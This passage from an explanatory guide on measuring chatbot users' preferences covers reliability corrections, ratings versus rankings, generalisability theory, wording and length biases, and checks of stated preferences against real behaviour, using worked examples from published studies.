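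The correction also helps interpret the study of attitudes to authority. The two measures of attitude toward the father correlated 0.40, which is fairly close to the highest correlation that could be expected. The checklist measure had a reliability of only 0.24, which limits its expected correlation with any other measure to about √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The two measures of attitude toward the boss correlated negatively, and the correction cannot change the sign of a correlation.

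The corrected correlation will be too high if the estimate of reliability is too low. Suppose a developer uses a reliability of 0.5 from a study in which some users changed their minds between rounds, but the right value for two methods used on the same day is 0.7. The corrected correlation should then be 0.43 instead of 0.60. The corrected correlation can also be too high if the two methods share random errors. For example, users who answer both sets of questions in one sitting may favour short answers in both because they are in a hurry. If this accounts for 0.10 of the observed correlation of 0.30, the remaining 0.20 corresponds to a corrected correlation of 0.40.

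Correcting for unreliability increases the sampling error along with the estimate. With 100 users, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47. After correction, it runs from 0.22 to 0.94, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also doesn't remove bias shared by the two methods, so the corrected correlation could be close to 1 even if neither method measures the target attitude.

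A developer also shouldn't use the corrected figure to judge how well the scores will work in a product. It describes what two noiseless methods would show, but the product will set answer length from the noisy scores.

### Using duplicate measurements

The economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv showed in 2019 how researchers can deal with noise by measuring each attitude twice. They used repeated surveys of Caltech students, whose answers affected their pay.

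Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly a taste for brevity, *X*, predicts how often people stop reading, *Y*. Noise in *X* flattens the relationship, so with a reliability of 0.5 a true slope of 1 appears as 0.5. A duplicate measurement solves the problem if its errors are independent of the errors in the original:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, X_2)}{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}$$

Neither covariance contains noise, because the errors in *X*₁, *X*₂ and *Y* are unrelated. Economists call *X*₂ an instrument for *X*₁. Gillen and his colleagues use each measurement as an instrument for the other and combine the results, which wastes less data than giving each a fixed role.

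Noise in a control variable is especially misleading. Suppose phone users stop reading sooner than laptop users only because they like brevity more. If the measure of this preference has a reliability of 0.5 within each group, controlling for it removes only half the difference, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the other half to the phone. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. In one experiment, women chose to compete less often than men even with controls for confidence and attitude to risk, but the gap largely disappeared with better controls. The three researchers warn that noise may lead people to mistake known phenomena for new ones.

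Duplicates have the same weakness as Spearman's correction. Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, points out that the estimate remains biased if the measurement error is correlated with the true value, with other variables in the model or with the instrument. Two rating tasks would probably have this problem, since a generous user will be generous in both. To address this, Li calculates a range of possible results under stated limits on how far the measurement can deviate from the truth. A developer could also make the duplicates less alike by using different topics and layouts.

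### Choosing and pricing

Sometimes two methods disagree in a consistent direction, and correcting for noise won't reconcile them. Preference reversals are the classic example. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

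In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) contradicted their choice every time they had chosen the safer bet, by asking for more money for the riskier one.

Of the 173 students, 144 never chose the riskier bet while putting a higher price on the safer one. If people had a single ranking of the bets and made mistakes equally often when choosing and pricing, this contradiction would be as common as the opposite one. Economists suspected that people were careless because nothing was at stake, or that they inflated their selling prices out of a bargaining habit. Grether and Plott tested such explanations in 1979, partly in the hope of discrediting the finding, but the reversals persisted when people played for real money.

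A test-retest study of only the choice task or only the pricing task could easily miss the problem, since people may choose the safer bet and overprice the riskier one every time. Similarly, a company that asks customers what they would pay for a feature may get a different ranking from one that asks them to choose between two plans, even if both rankings are repeatable.

### Ratings against rankings of chatbot answers

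In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two common ways of collecting judgments for training chatbots. Annotators either rated single answers from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two answers, with the option of calling them equal. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human annotators judged 500 pairs in both formats, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether these rankings matched the direct choices.

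The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs judged by humans and 58% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, they favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of the human comparisons. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

| Human verdicts on the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
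| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Ties don't explain all of the disagreement between the two formats. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across all pairs, the verdicts matched 40.6% of the time, and chance alone would produce about 33%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11.

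We can't tell how much of this disagreement comes from the format, because different people did the ratings and the rankings (13 in each group). Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between people within the ranking format, awarding half a point when only one of two verdicts was a tie. Agreement between one annotator and the combined verdict of three others was 62.7%. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings (40.6% plus half of 45%), so people disagreed about as much across formats as they did within the ranking format. The format may still have some effect, because the comparison between formats used three people's combined judgments on both sides, which should be less noisy than a single annotator's.

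The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo don't have this problem, since the same model gave both the ratings and the rankings. But the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers, and this rule probably created many of the mismatches. The model's ratings and rankings favoured opposite answers in only 8.9% of comparisons.

The response scale does not seem to be the only cause. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two answers shown together, the implied winners still differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing the alternative may draw attention to different qualities. Noise may also contribute, since the pairs with inconsistent verdicts had more similar ratings on average.

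The researchers then tested whether the format affects the apparent success of training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Human judges compared these picks, and ordinary Alpaca-7B answers, with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate:

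| How humans judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on rankings looks twice as effective as training on ratings when people evaluate the results by ranking them, and slightly less effective when they rate them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that in each evaluation format, the model trained on that format does better. They found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The human evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A win rate based on 553 comparisons has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference in the bottom row could easily be noise. Still, a developer who trains and evaluates a chatbot with the same format can't tell whether people like its answers more or whether it has learned what wins in that format. Adding a second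 format to the evaluation would help guard against this with little extra work.

### Generalisability theory

A matrix shows whether methods agree, but a developer can use generalisability theory to work out how many methods are needed. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in full in 1972. In this theory, a "facet" is any condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the question format or the occasion. The researcher varies the facets systematically and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each one and from their combinations.

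Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, provides a recent example. It comes from a short research sprint and concerns the preferences of AI models, not users, but the design carries over. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered in five formats, with five repeats:

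- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
- a task in which an option earned points but carried a cost, described in numbers, that rose until the model gave up the points
- the same task with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

The aim was to measure each model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes relative to each other. Three variances determine how well a profile generalises. The part that belongs to a model whatever the format was 0.0279, the part that changed with the format was 0.1963, and the variation between repeats was 0.3279. With *n*_f formats and *n*_r repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

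$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n_f} + \dfrac{0.3279}{n_f\,n_r}}$$

Unlike the reliability coefficient, it also counts changes between formats as error. Using five formats and five repeats gives 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) ≈ 0.348. Asking once in a single format gives 0.051.

For the coefficient to reach 0.80, the two error terms must sum to a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, their sum is 0.2619/*n*_f, so the study would need 0.2619/0.0070 ≈ 37.5 formats, which rounds up to 38. Adding repeats instead of formats would not be enough, because with five formats even an unlimited number of repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.42.

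Hung also reports that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's profile from another's depends on the format (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876). In 200 simulated datasets with no format effect, the same calculation never gave more than 44.2%. The coefficient was well above average for some outcomes, such as human oversight (0.894), but zero for four others, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation.

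The figure of 38 is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The variance analysis requires a score in every cell, and 158 of the 3,000 cells had none, so Hung dropped three of the eight models. Among those dropped, Hermes often ran past the length limit, and Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates. The results therefore describe five models that answered nearly everything, and the missing answers were not a random sample.

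Dropping any one format, any one remaining model, or a group of four unusual outcomes gave values between 77.7% and 93.4%, instead of 87.6%. If only the format-independent variance changed, these limits would correspond to roughly 19 and 76 formats. The calculation also assumes that new formats, like the first five, would resemble a random sample. But the choice and prediction formats correlated 0.99 and the two cost tasks 0.86, so adding near-copies of existing formats would achieve little. The choice format was unrelated to the numerical cost task (0.01) and correlated −0.29 with the verbal one.

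Hung acknowledges that the negative correlation could come from a scoring error in the verbal task, but removing any single format still left the format-dependent share above 81%. Hung standardised the scores within each model and format, so the study cannot measure overall differences between models. All the calls took place within 102 minutes, and Hung planned a behavioural task but never built it. The results also cannot show whether the formats measured the models' preferences badly or the models had no stable preferences to measure.

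To apply the design to users, a developer would replace the models with a few hundred users and the outcomes with attitudes such as liking for brevity, warmth and directness. The formats might be ratings, choices and self-descriptions. Suppose that for brevity, 0.40 of the variance belongs to users whatever the format, 0.30 changes with the format and 0.30 is noise between repeats. If each user is willing to complete six sets of questions, the developer can divide them in several ways:

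| Formats | Repeats of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |

Each row takes users about the same time. Designing six sensible formats would be hard, but going from one format to two gives half the possible improvement.

### What to do when methods disagree

Before choosing between methods, a developer should check whether they disagree by more than noise would produce. If they do, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method measures the attitude, only one of them does, or the attitude is not a single thing. For example, someone may like brief answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. Two methods that use different mixes of these questions will give different results even though both are accurate.

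Averaging works well when each method measures the attitude with its own separate errors. In the brevity and warmth matrix, if we assume that the methods share no bias, ratings correlate 0.67 with the target attitude and choices 0.71. The average of the two, once put on the same scale, correlates 0.80. But if the ratings had measured something unrelated, averaging would have lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.50. Averaging also handles preference reversals poorly, because the result depends on how much weight the developer happens to give each task.

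When the methods disagree in a consistent direction, it usually makes sense to keep the one closest to the intended use. A company that wants to set a price should ask about prices, and one that wants to decide which of two plans to show first should ask people to choose. The intended use has to be specific: "improving the chatbot" is too vague to favour ratings or choices, but a feature that lets users pick between two drafts is a good reason to rely on choices. A method that resembles the product can still be biased. If users mistake length for quality in both the study and the product, their choices in the study will predict which draft they pick but not which one serves them better.

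When the two methods lead to different decisions and the developer has no reason to favour either, it is reasonable to trust neither. The developer can keep the current default, let users set the length themselves, or add a third method with different weaknesses.

A developer can also decide user by user whether to personalise answer length. Suppose ratings and choices each identify whether a user prefers short or long answers 75% of the time, with independent errors. The two methods will agree for 62.5% of users, and when they agree they will be right 90% of the time (0.5625/0.625). For everyone else the two results cancel out, and the best guess is whatever most users prefer. The developer could personalise the length for users whose results agree and give the others the default.

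## Testing whether answers respond to the right things

Two methods can agree because users react to the same irrelevant feature in both. A developer can check for this by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the answers change. An invariance test changes something irrelevant to the target attitude, such as the position of the answers on the screen, and the results should stay the same. A sensitivity test changes something relevant, and the results should move in the right direction by a sensible amount. A method has to pass both tests, because it would pass any invariance test if users rated everything 50 out of 100.

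### Designing the tests

In a paired design, the same user answers the original question and the changed one, in random order and with other questions in between. Users contradict themselves even when the question stays the same, so the study should include identical repeats as a baseline. If users change their answers on 20% of identical repeats and on 26% of questions with a new layout, the layout explains about 6 percentage points.

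The share of users who switch doesn't show whether the change pushes them in one direction. Suppose 200 users compare a short answer with a long one twice, once with the answers side by side and once with one above the other. In the second layout, 30 users switch to the short answer and 14 to the long one. The short answer gains (30 − 14)/200 = 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(30 + 14)/200 ≈ 3.3 points. The layout probably has an effect, but it could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 14.5.

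A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small. The developer should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter for the product, then check whether the data rule out a shift of that size. If 20% of users switch answers, measuring the net shift with a margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 850 users.

A combination of the two tests can show why a user picks long answers. The developer writes two longer versions of a short, correct answer, one with useful detail and one with the same amount of padding, and asks users to compare each with the original. The percentages are illustrative:

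| User | Picks the detailed version over the short one | Picks the padded version over the short one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 75% | 50% or less |
| Mistakes length for quality | 75% | 75% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |

Real users will often fall in between. If they pick the detailed version 75% of the time and the padded one 60%, the score differences are 1.10 and 0.41, so length alone would explain over a third of the effect. Length could explain more if padding also annoys people.

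*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a practical way to make such pairs. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly constant. The researchers then collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature. A rewrite can easily change more than the intended feature, so people who don't know the purpose of the study should check the pairs first.

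The layout of the test can also introduce a second difference between the answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI systems that evaluate answers, the formatted answer always came first in the original run. A preference for formatting would have looked the same as a preference for the first position, so the researchers ran the 50 pairs again in the opposite order and averaged the results.

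### Which features are irrelevant?

An option's position is irrelevant to almost any attitude, but it can affect which option people choose. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

Length is harder to classify. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for longer answers. Choices should respond to length that adds detail when the target is how much detail the customer wants, but not to length itself when the target is which answer the customer believes is correct. Similarly, bold text may help a reader find the dose in a medical answer but doesn't affect whether the dose is right.

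Even wordings with the same literal meaning can convey different things. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Researchers usually call this a framing effect and treat it as an error, but a patient may reasonably take a doctor's choice to mention survival as a hint that the treatment is good. To test only the effect of the wording, the researcher has to make clear that the choice of words carries no such hint.

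### A wording test on harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether ratings change with a prompt's wording in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers interpret large differences as a sign that people construct their judgments from the surface wording.

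This interpretation depends on the pairs being equivalent. The researchers found them by measuring text similarity with a language model, which produced seven pairs. On reading these, they decided that four of the seven differed in how harmful they were, so text similarity clearly doesn't establish equivalence. The table shows the average ratings:

| Topic of the pair | Researchers' verdict | Average ratings | Difference |
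|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives | Equivalent | 6.2 and 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Finding flaws in software | Equivalent | 48.2 and 49.3 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear reactor | Equivalent | 79.6 and 64.7 | 14.9 |
| Student records | Different | 28.4 and 51.1 | 22.7 |
| Online grooming | Different | 85.9 and 79.5 | 6.3 |
| Animal cruelty | Different | 68.2 and 74.2 | 5.9 |
| Self-injury | Different | 63.1 and 68.4 | 5.3 |

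The last four rows amount to a sensitivity test. All four averages moved in the direction the researchers expected, although 7.9% of individual differences were more than 15 points in the wrong direction. But the supposedly irrelevant change to the reactor prompt had a larger effect than three of the four relevant changes.

The two reactor prompts probably aren't equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, which sounds like an attempt to cause an accident. The other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which could come from a reckless operator. A reader could reasonably think the first is more harmful, but could also think the second is, because it disables a safety system.

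The software prompts also differ, since one specifies that the researcher won't exploit the flaws and the other instead asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves treat a stated safety purpose as a reason for a lower rating when they compare the self-injury prompts. The Goldman Sachs prompts ask for different facts and are equivalent only in being harmless.

Noise could also explain much of the 16.7%. PluriHarms has no identical repeats to serve as a baseline. If each rating had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of differences would exceed 30 points even if the wording had no effect. That model doesn't fit perfectly, since it predicts that only 52% of differences would be 15 points or less. Most people were probably steadier than this, and a minority much less steady.

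The researchers also report a broader inconsistency rate of 36% across all seven pairs. They counted 240 cases as inconsistent because the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In about 106 of these, the person gave the higher rating to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful, and so responded correctly to a real difference.

A supplementary survey of 15 people adds little. It found an average shift of 17.7 points across two reworded pairs, but only about two participants' answers differed by 15 points or more on either pair, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

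A better test would start with pairs of prompts written to differ only in wording. A separate group would judge whether the prompts in each pair ask for the same thing, and raters would see some prompts twice, unchanged.

### Swapping people's choices

Researchers often ask people to explain their choices in order to find out which features they responded to. Wu tested whether such explanations can be trusted. In the experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. But on four comparisons per person, the page showed the other answer and said the person had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

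| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise or comments | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications in the third row are good evidence that people can give sincere-sounding reasons that played no part in their choice. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the answer they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

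However, the 9% probably underestimates how many people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the page showed the wrong answer. The 69 justifications in the second row suggest that some people remembered what they had chosen, even if they didn't object. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swaps afterwards. Some may have assumed the website had a minor fault and carried on.

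Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that people's preferences are stable. But the participants never made the same choice again, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently. Someone can pick the better answer for a good reason and then fail to notice a swap because the page no longer shows both answers. The swaps also happened after the click that recorded each choice, so they don't show that the recorded choices were wrong.

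Weak preferences may have contributed to the result, since people who barely prefer one answer may not mind defending the other. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many comparisons were close.

A developer who wants explanations should keep both answers on the screen while users write them. Collecting any repeated choices before the explanations is also safer. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people who had accepted a swapped choice tended to favour the swapped face later, so asking for an explanation could change the preference the developer is trying to measure.

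### Paying to save birds

The best-known sensitivity test comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Desvousges and colleagues reported it in 1993, as part of research that Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds died each year in uncovered oil ponds, and asked people how much their households would pay for nets to prevent the deaths. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

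A hundredfold increase in birds therefore raised the average payment by only 10%. The implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents per household to about 0.04 cents. Critics of contingent valuation, such as the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, argued that people answering such questions express support for a good cause rather than estimate what the specific outcome is worth to them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people imagine a single bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, however many birds the question mentions.

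Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the study. Michael Hanemann, another economist, objected that the researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and had described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages could have seen all three as small problems. In 1997, Richard Carson reviewed other contingent valuation studies and found that in most of them, answers did respond to scope, the quantity of the good on offer.

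Researchers also disagree about how large the response should be. Economic theory requires that people pay at least as much to save more birds, but it does not require them to pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many, because the first 2,000 birds may matter most to them and their budgets are limited. An expert panel for the US government agency NOAA, chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, treated inadequate responsiveness to scope as a reason to consider a survey unreliable. Some of its members later explained that the response had to be plausibly large as well as statistically significant. By that standard, a response of 10% is hard to defend if respondents went by the number of birds, but easier to defend if they went by the percentages.

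A chatbot developer could ask users how many extra seconds they would wait for an answer with one fewer error, or with ten fewer. The developer should write down a plausible range for the difference between the two waits before seeing the results. A paired design, in which the same people answer both questions, makes the test easier to pass because they will realise that avoiding ten errors should be worth a longer wait. Using separate groups, as in the bird study, makes the test stricter but requires more people.

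### Length and style in votes between chatbots

In *MultiPref*, a preference dataset that *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses, the longer answer wins 73% of the many comparisons in which it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, though it may often have been the better answer.

*JudgmentBench* comes closer to an experiment. When the researchers reversed which legal text was longer, the share of lawyers' judgments that favoured the better original fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They model the first figure as 50 + *Q* + *L* and the second as 50 + *Q* − *L*, where *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else. Solving for both gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share not due to length runs from 6% to 57%. It also assumes that the rewriting changed only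 length.

A larger length gap in the original comparisons didn't make lawyers noticeably more likely to prefer the better text. They may have responded more to which text was longer than to how much longer it was.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied a much larger set of votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They had 137,293 votes with a clear winner, and used 127,092 of them to estimate the effects of length, formatting and language together. Their model adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

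$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f$$

Here *P* is the probability that chatbot A wins, the β terms are the two chatbots' ratings, Δ_*f* is the difference between the answers in feature *f*, measured in standard deviations, and γ_*f* is the weight of that feature. The main results, for a difference of one standard deviation, were:

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate between otherwise equal answers |
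|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small for a single vote and depend on which other variables the model includes. Bold text had an effect of +20.4% on the same votes when the model included formatting but not length, since answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be longer. The effect of length was +44.6% for shorter answers but only +6.3% for those above the median length.

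Position had almost no overall effect, with chatbot A winning 49.94% of the votes. But some users may favour the left side and others the right, and these preferences could cancel out in the average.

To adjust a ranking for style, researchers fit the model and rank the chatbots by β alone. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai, a major chatbot leaderboard, has used a version of this method by default since May 2025. That version adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text.

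Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes and its answers are 1.5 standard deviations longer. Adjusting for length, using the effect from Compar:IA, lowers its win rate to about 57%. Small adjustments like this can change a ranking a lot when many models have similar ratings. In the Compar:IA data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while its gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48.

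Adjusting the ranking for style makes it harder for a chatbot to climb just by adding bold text. But the calculation is the same whether users overrate long answers or long answers are more useful. If long answers are more useful, the adjustment removes part of what users value. Adjusting for vocabulary has the same problem, since a more specific answer may use more varied words. The adjustment also doesn't correct for styles it doesn't measure, such as flattery, and it applies one average effect to everyone, even if some users like lists and others dislike them. It changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes can still learn to favour bold text.

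Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the rankings made them agree better with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. For the 38 models in both sources, the rank correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the formatting adjustment made the ranking worse, but nothing suggests that it helped. Agreement with ability tests would also be weak evidence of a better ranking if the goal is to measure what users like. They sensibly recommend publishing both rankings, and say that finding out how much of the style effect is bias would require varying the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

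### Interfaces that teach people how to answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, deliberately uses an interface's effect on answers, which developers usually treat as a problem. A system that learns preferences from choices relies on an assumption about how people choose based on what they want. If people choose differently, the system will infer the wrong preferences, so the researchers tried to make people's choices fit the assumption.

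One study compared two assumptions about how people judge a sequence of actions. They might judge it by the results so far ("partial return") or by how close the decisions came to the best possible ones ("regret"). For example, winning the lottery is a good result, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. The control group in the question-wording experiment saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether each change made choices fit the intended assumption significantly better:

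| Change | People per group | Results so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

People's choices can be steered, at least in a simple game, but the groups were small and the effect of the question was modest. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging paths instead moved choices significantly toward the decision-quality assumption. Training people to judge by results made their choices fit the assumption that people judge this way, but the system still learned the game's goals poorly from those choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the assumption itself.

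The researchers taught all participants the same scoring rules, which let them check what the system learned against a known goal. The experiments therefore can't show whether the answers remained the participants' own preferences. A chatbot's users have no such rules, and an instruction that changes their choices may also change what those choices measure. Asking "Which answer is better reasoned?" is different from asking "Which answer would you rather receive?", even if the first question produces more predictable choices.

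Suppose 60% of users want detailed answers and 40% want short ones, but a developer's model assumes that everyone wants short ones. The model correctly predicts 40% of users' choices. The developer then trains users to see the merits of brevity, after which 90% choose the short answer and the model's accuracy rises to 90%. If users still want what they wanted before the training when they use the chatbot in everyday life, a chatbot that follows the model will give 60% of them answers of the wrong length.

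Developers can reasonably teach people how to use a response format, for example by explaining that they should judge only the answer on the screen and not the chatbot in general. But telling people how much weight to give brevity or accuracy supplies part of the preference. A developer who wants to measure users' own preferences can test the training by randomly assigning users to training or no training, setting up the chatbot from each person's answers, and letting them use it for a few weeks. If the trained users' choices fit the model better but they change their settings more often than untrained users do, the training has probably moved their answers away from what they want.

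## Comparing answers with what users do and later endorse

A developer can check the results of an elicitation method against a criterion, which is an outcome outside the method, such as the settings people choose in everyday use. For example, a developer who sets answer length from ten comparisons could check whether those comparisons predict the length each customer is using a month later.

The developer should choose the outcome before looking at the data. If 20 independent outcomes are tested at the usual 5% significance level and none is related to the answers, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be.

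The outcome also has to be more than another answer to a similar question. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, a German study, used people's hypothetical choices to predict how many would attend bowel cancer screening. The predictions agreed well with people's stated intentions, but both were much higher than actual attendance in Germany.

A product's default settings can also create false agreement between the comparisons and customers' behavior. If the developer sets each customer's default to the length that did best in the comparisons, and few customers open the settings, the comparisons will look accurate regardless of what customers want. The developer can avoid this by choosing each customer's default length at random.

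### Accuracy and the baseline

Suppose 80 of 100 customers are using long answers after a month, and the comparisons predicted their choices as follows:

| | Chose long | Chose short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted long | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Predicted short | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The method is right for 80 customers, the same number as a developer would get right by asking no questions and predicting "long" for everyone. Of the 20 customers for whom the method predicted "short", only half wanted short answers, so personalising their settings gains nothing.

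Sensitivity and specificity show more than accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of customers who chose long answers that the method predicted correctly, here 70/80 = 87.5%. Specificity is the same share for customers who chose short answers, here 10/20 = 50%. A method that ignored customers' responses and predicted "long" for a random 87.5% of them would have the same sensitivity, but a specificity of only 12.5%. The predictions therefore contain useful information only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

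They add up to 137.5% here, so the predictions do contain some. The predictions would be worth using if an unwanted long answer did twice as much harm as an unwanted short one. Following them would then cause 10 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 30 units of harm, compared with 20 × 2 = 40 from giving everyone long answers.

### Hypothetical and real health choices

Health economists have some of the best evidence on whether hypothetical choices predict real ones. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between imaginary options that differ in features such as cost, waiting time and side effects. Researchers estimate how much each feature matters, then predict what people would choose if the options were real.

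Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined six studies that compared predictions from these experiments with the same people's real decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up the option (sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 81% to 92%). They did so for only 34% of those who declined (specificity; 23% to 46%), wrongly predicting that the rest would accept.

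Across the studies combined, the predictions were about as accurate as guessing that everyone would take up the option. The predictions were right for 636 of 844 decisions (75.4%), and the guess would have been right for 638.

Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of uptake are reliable, but the accuracy of those predictions mostly reflects how many people accepted overall. Of the people the experiments predicted would accept, 81% did, compared with 76% of all participants. Of those predicted to decline, 49% did, compared with 24% of all participants. Predictions of refusal were therefore wrong about half the time, but they changed the odds more than predictions of acceptance did.

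A later review has better results. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, combined ten studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. Without the three studies by one research team, the figures fall to 85% and 39%. That team used a more elaborate statistical model than the others, but its studies may also have differed in other ways. The accuracy of individual studies varied widely:

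| Real choice | People | Took it up | Correct predictions | Best single guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination (2019) | 418 | 63% | 94% | 63% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2019) | 406 | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2022) | 568 | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns (2015) | 247 | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Heart check at a pharmacy (2016) | 133 | 29% | 43% | 71% |

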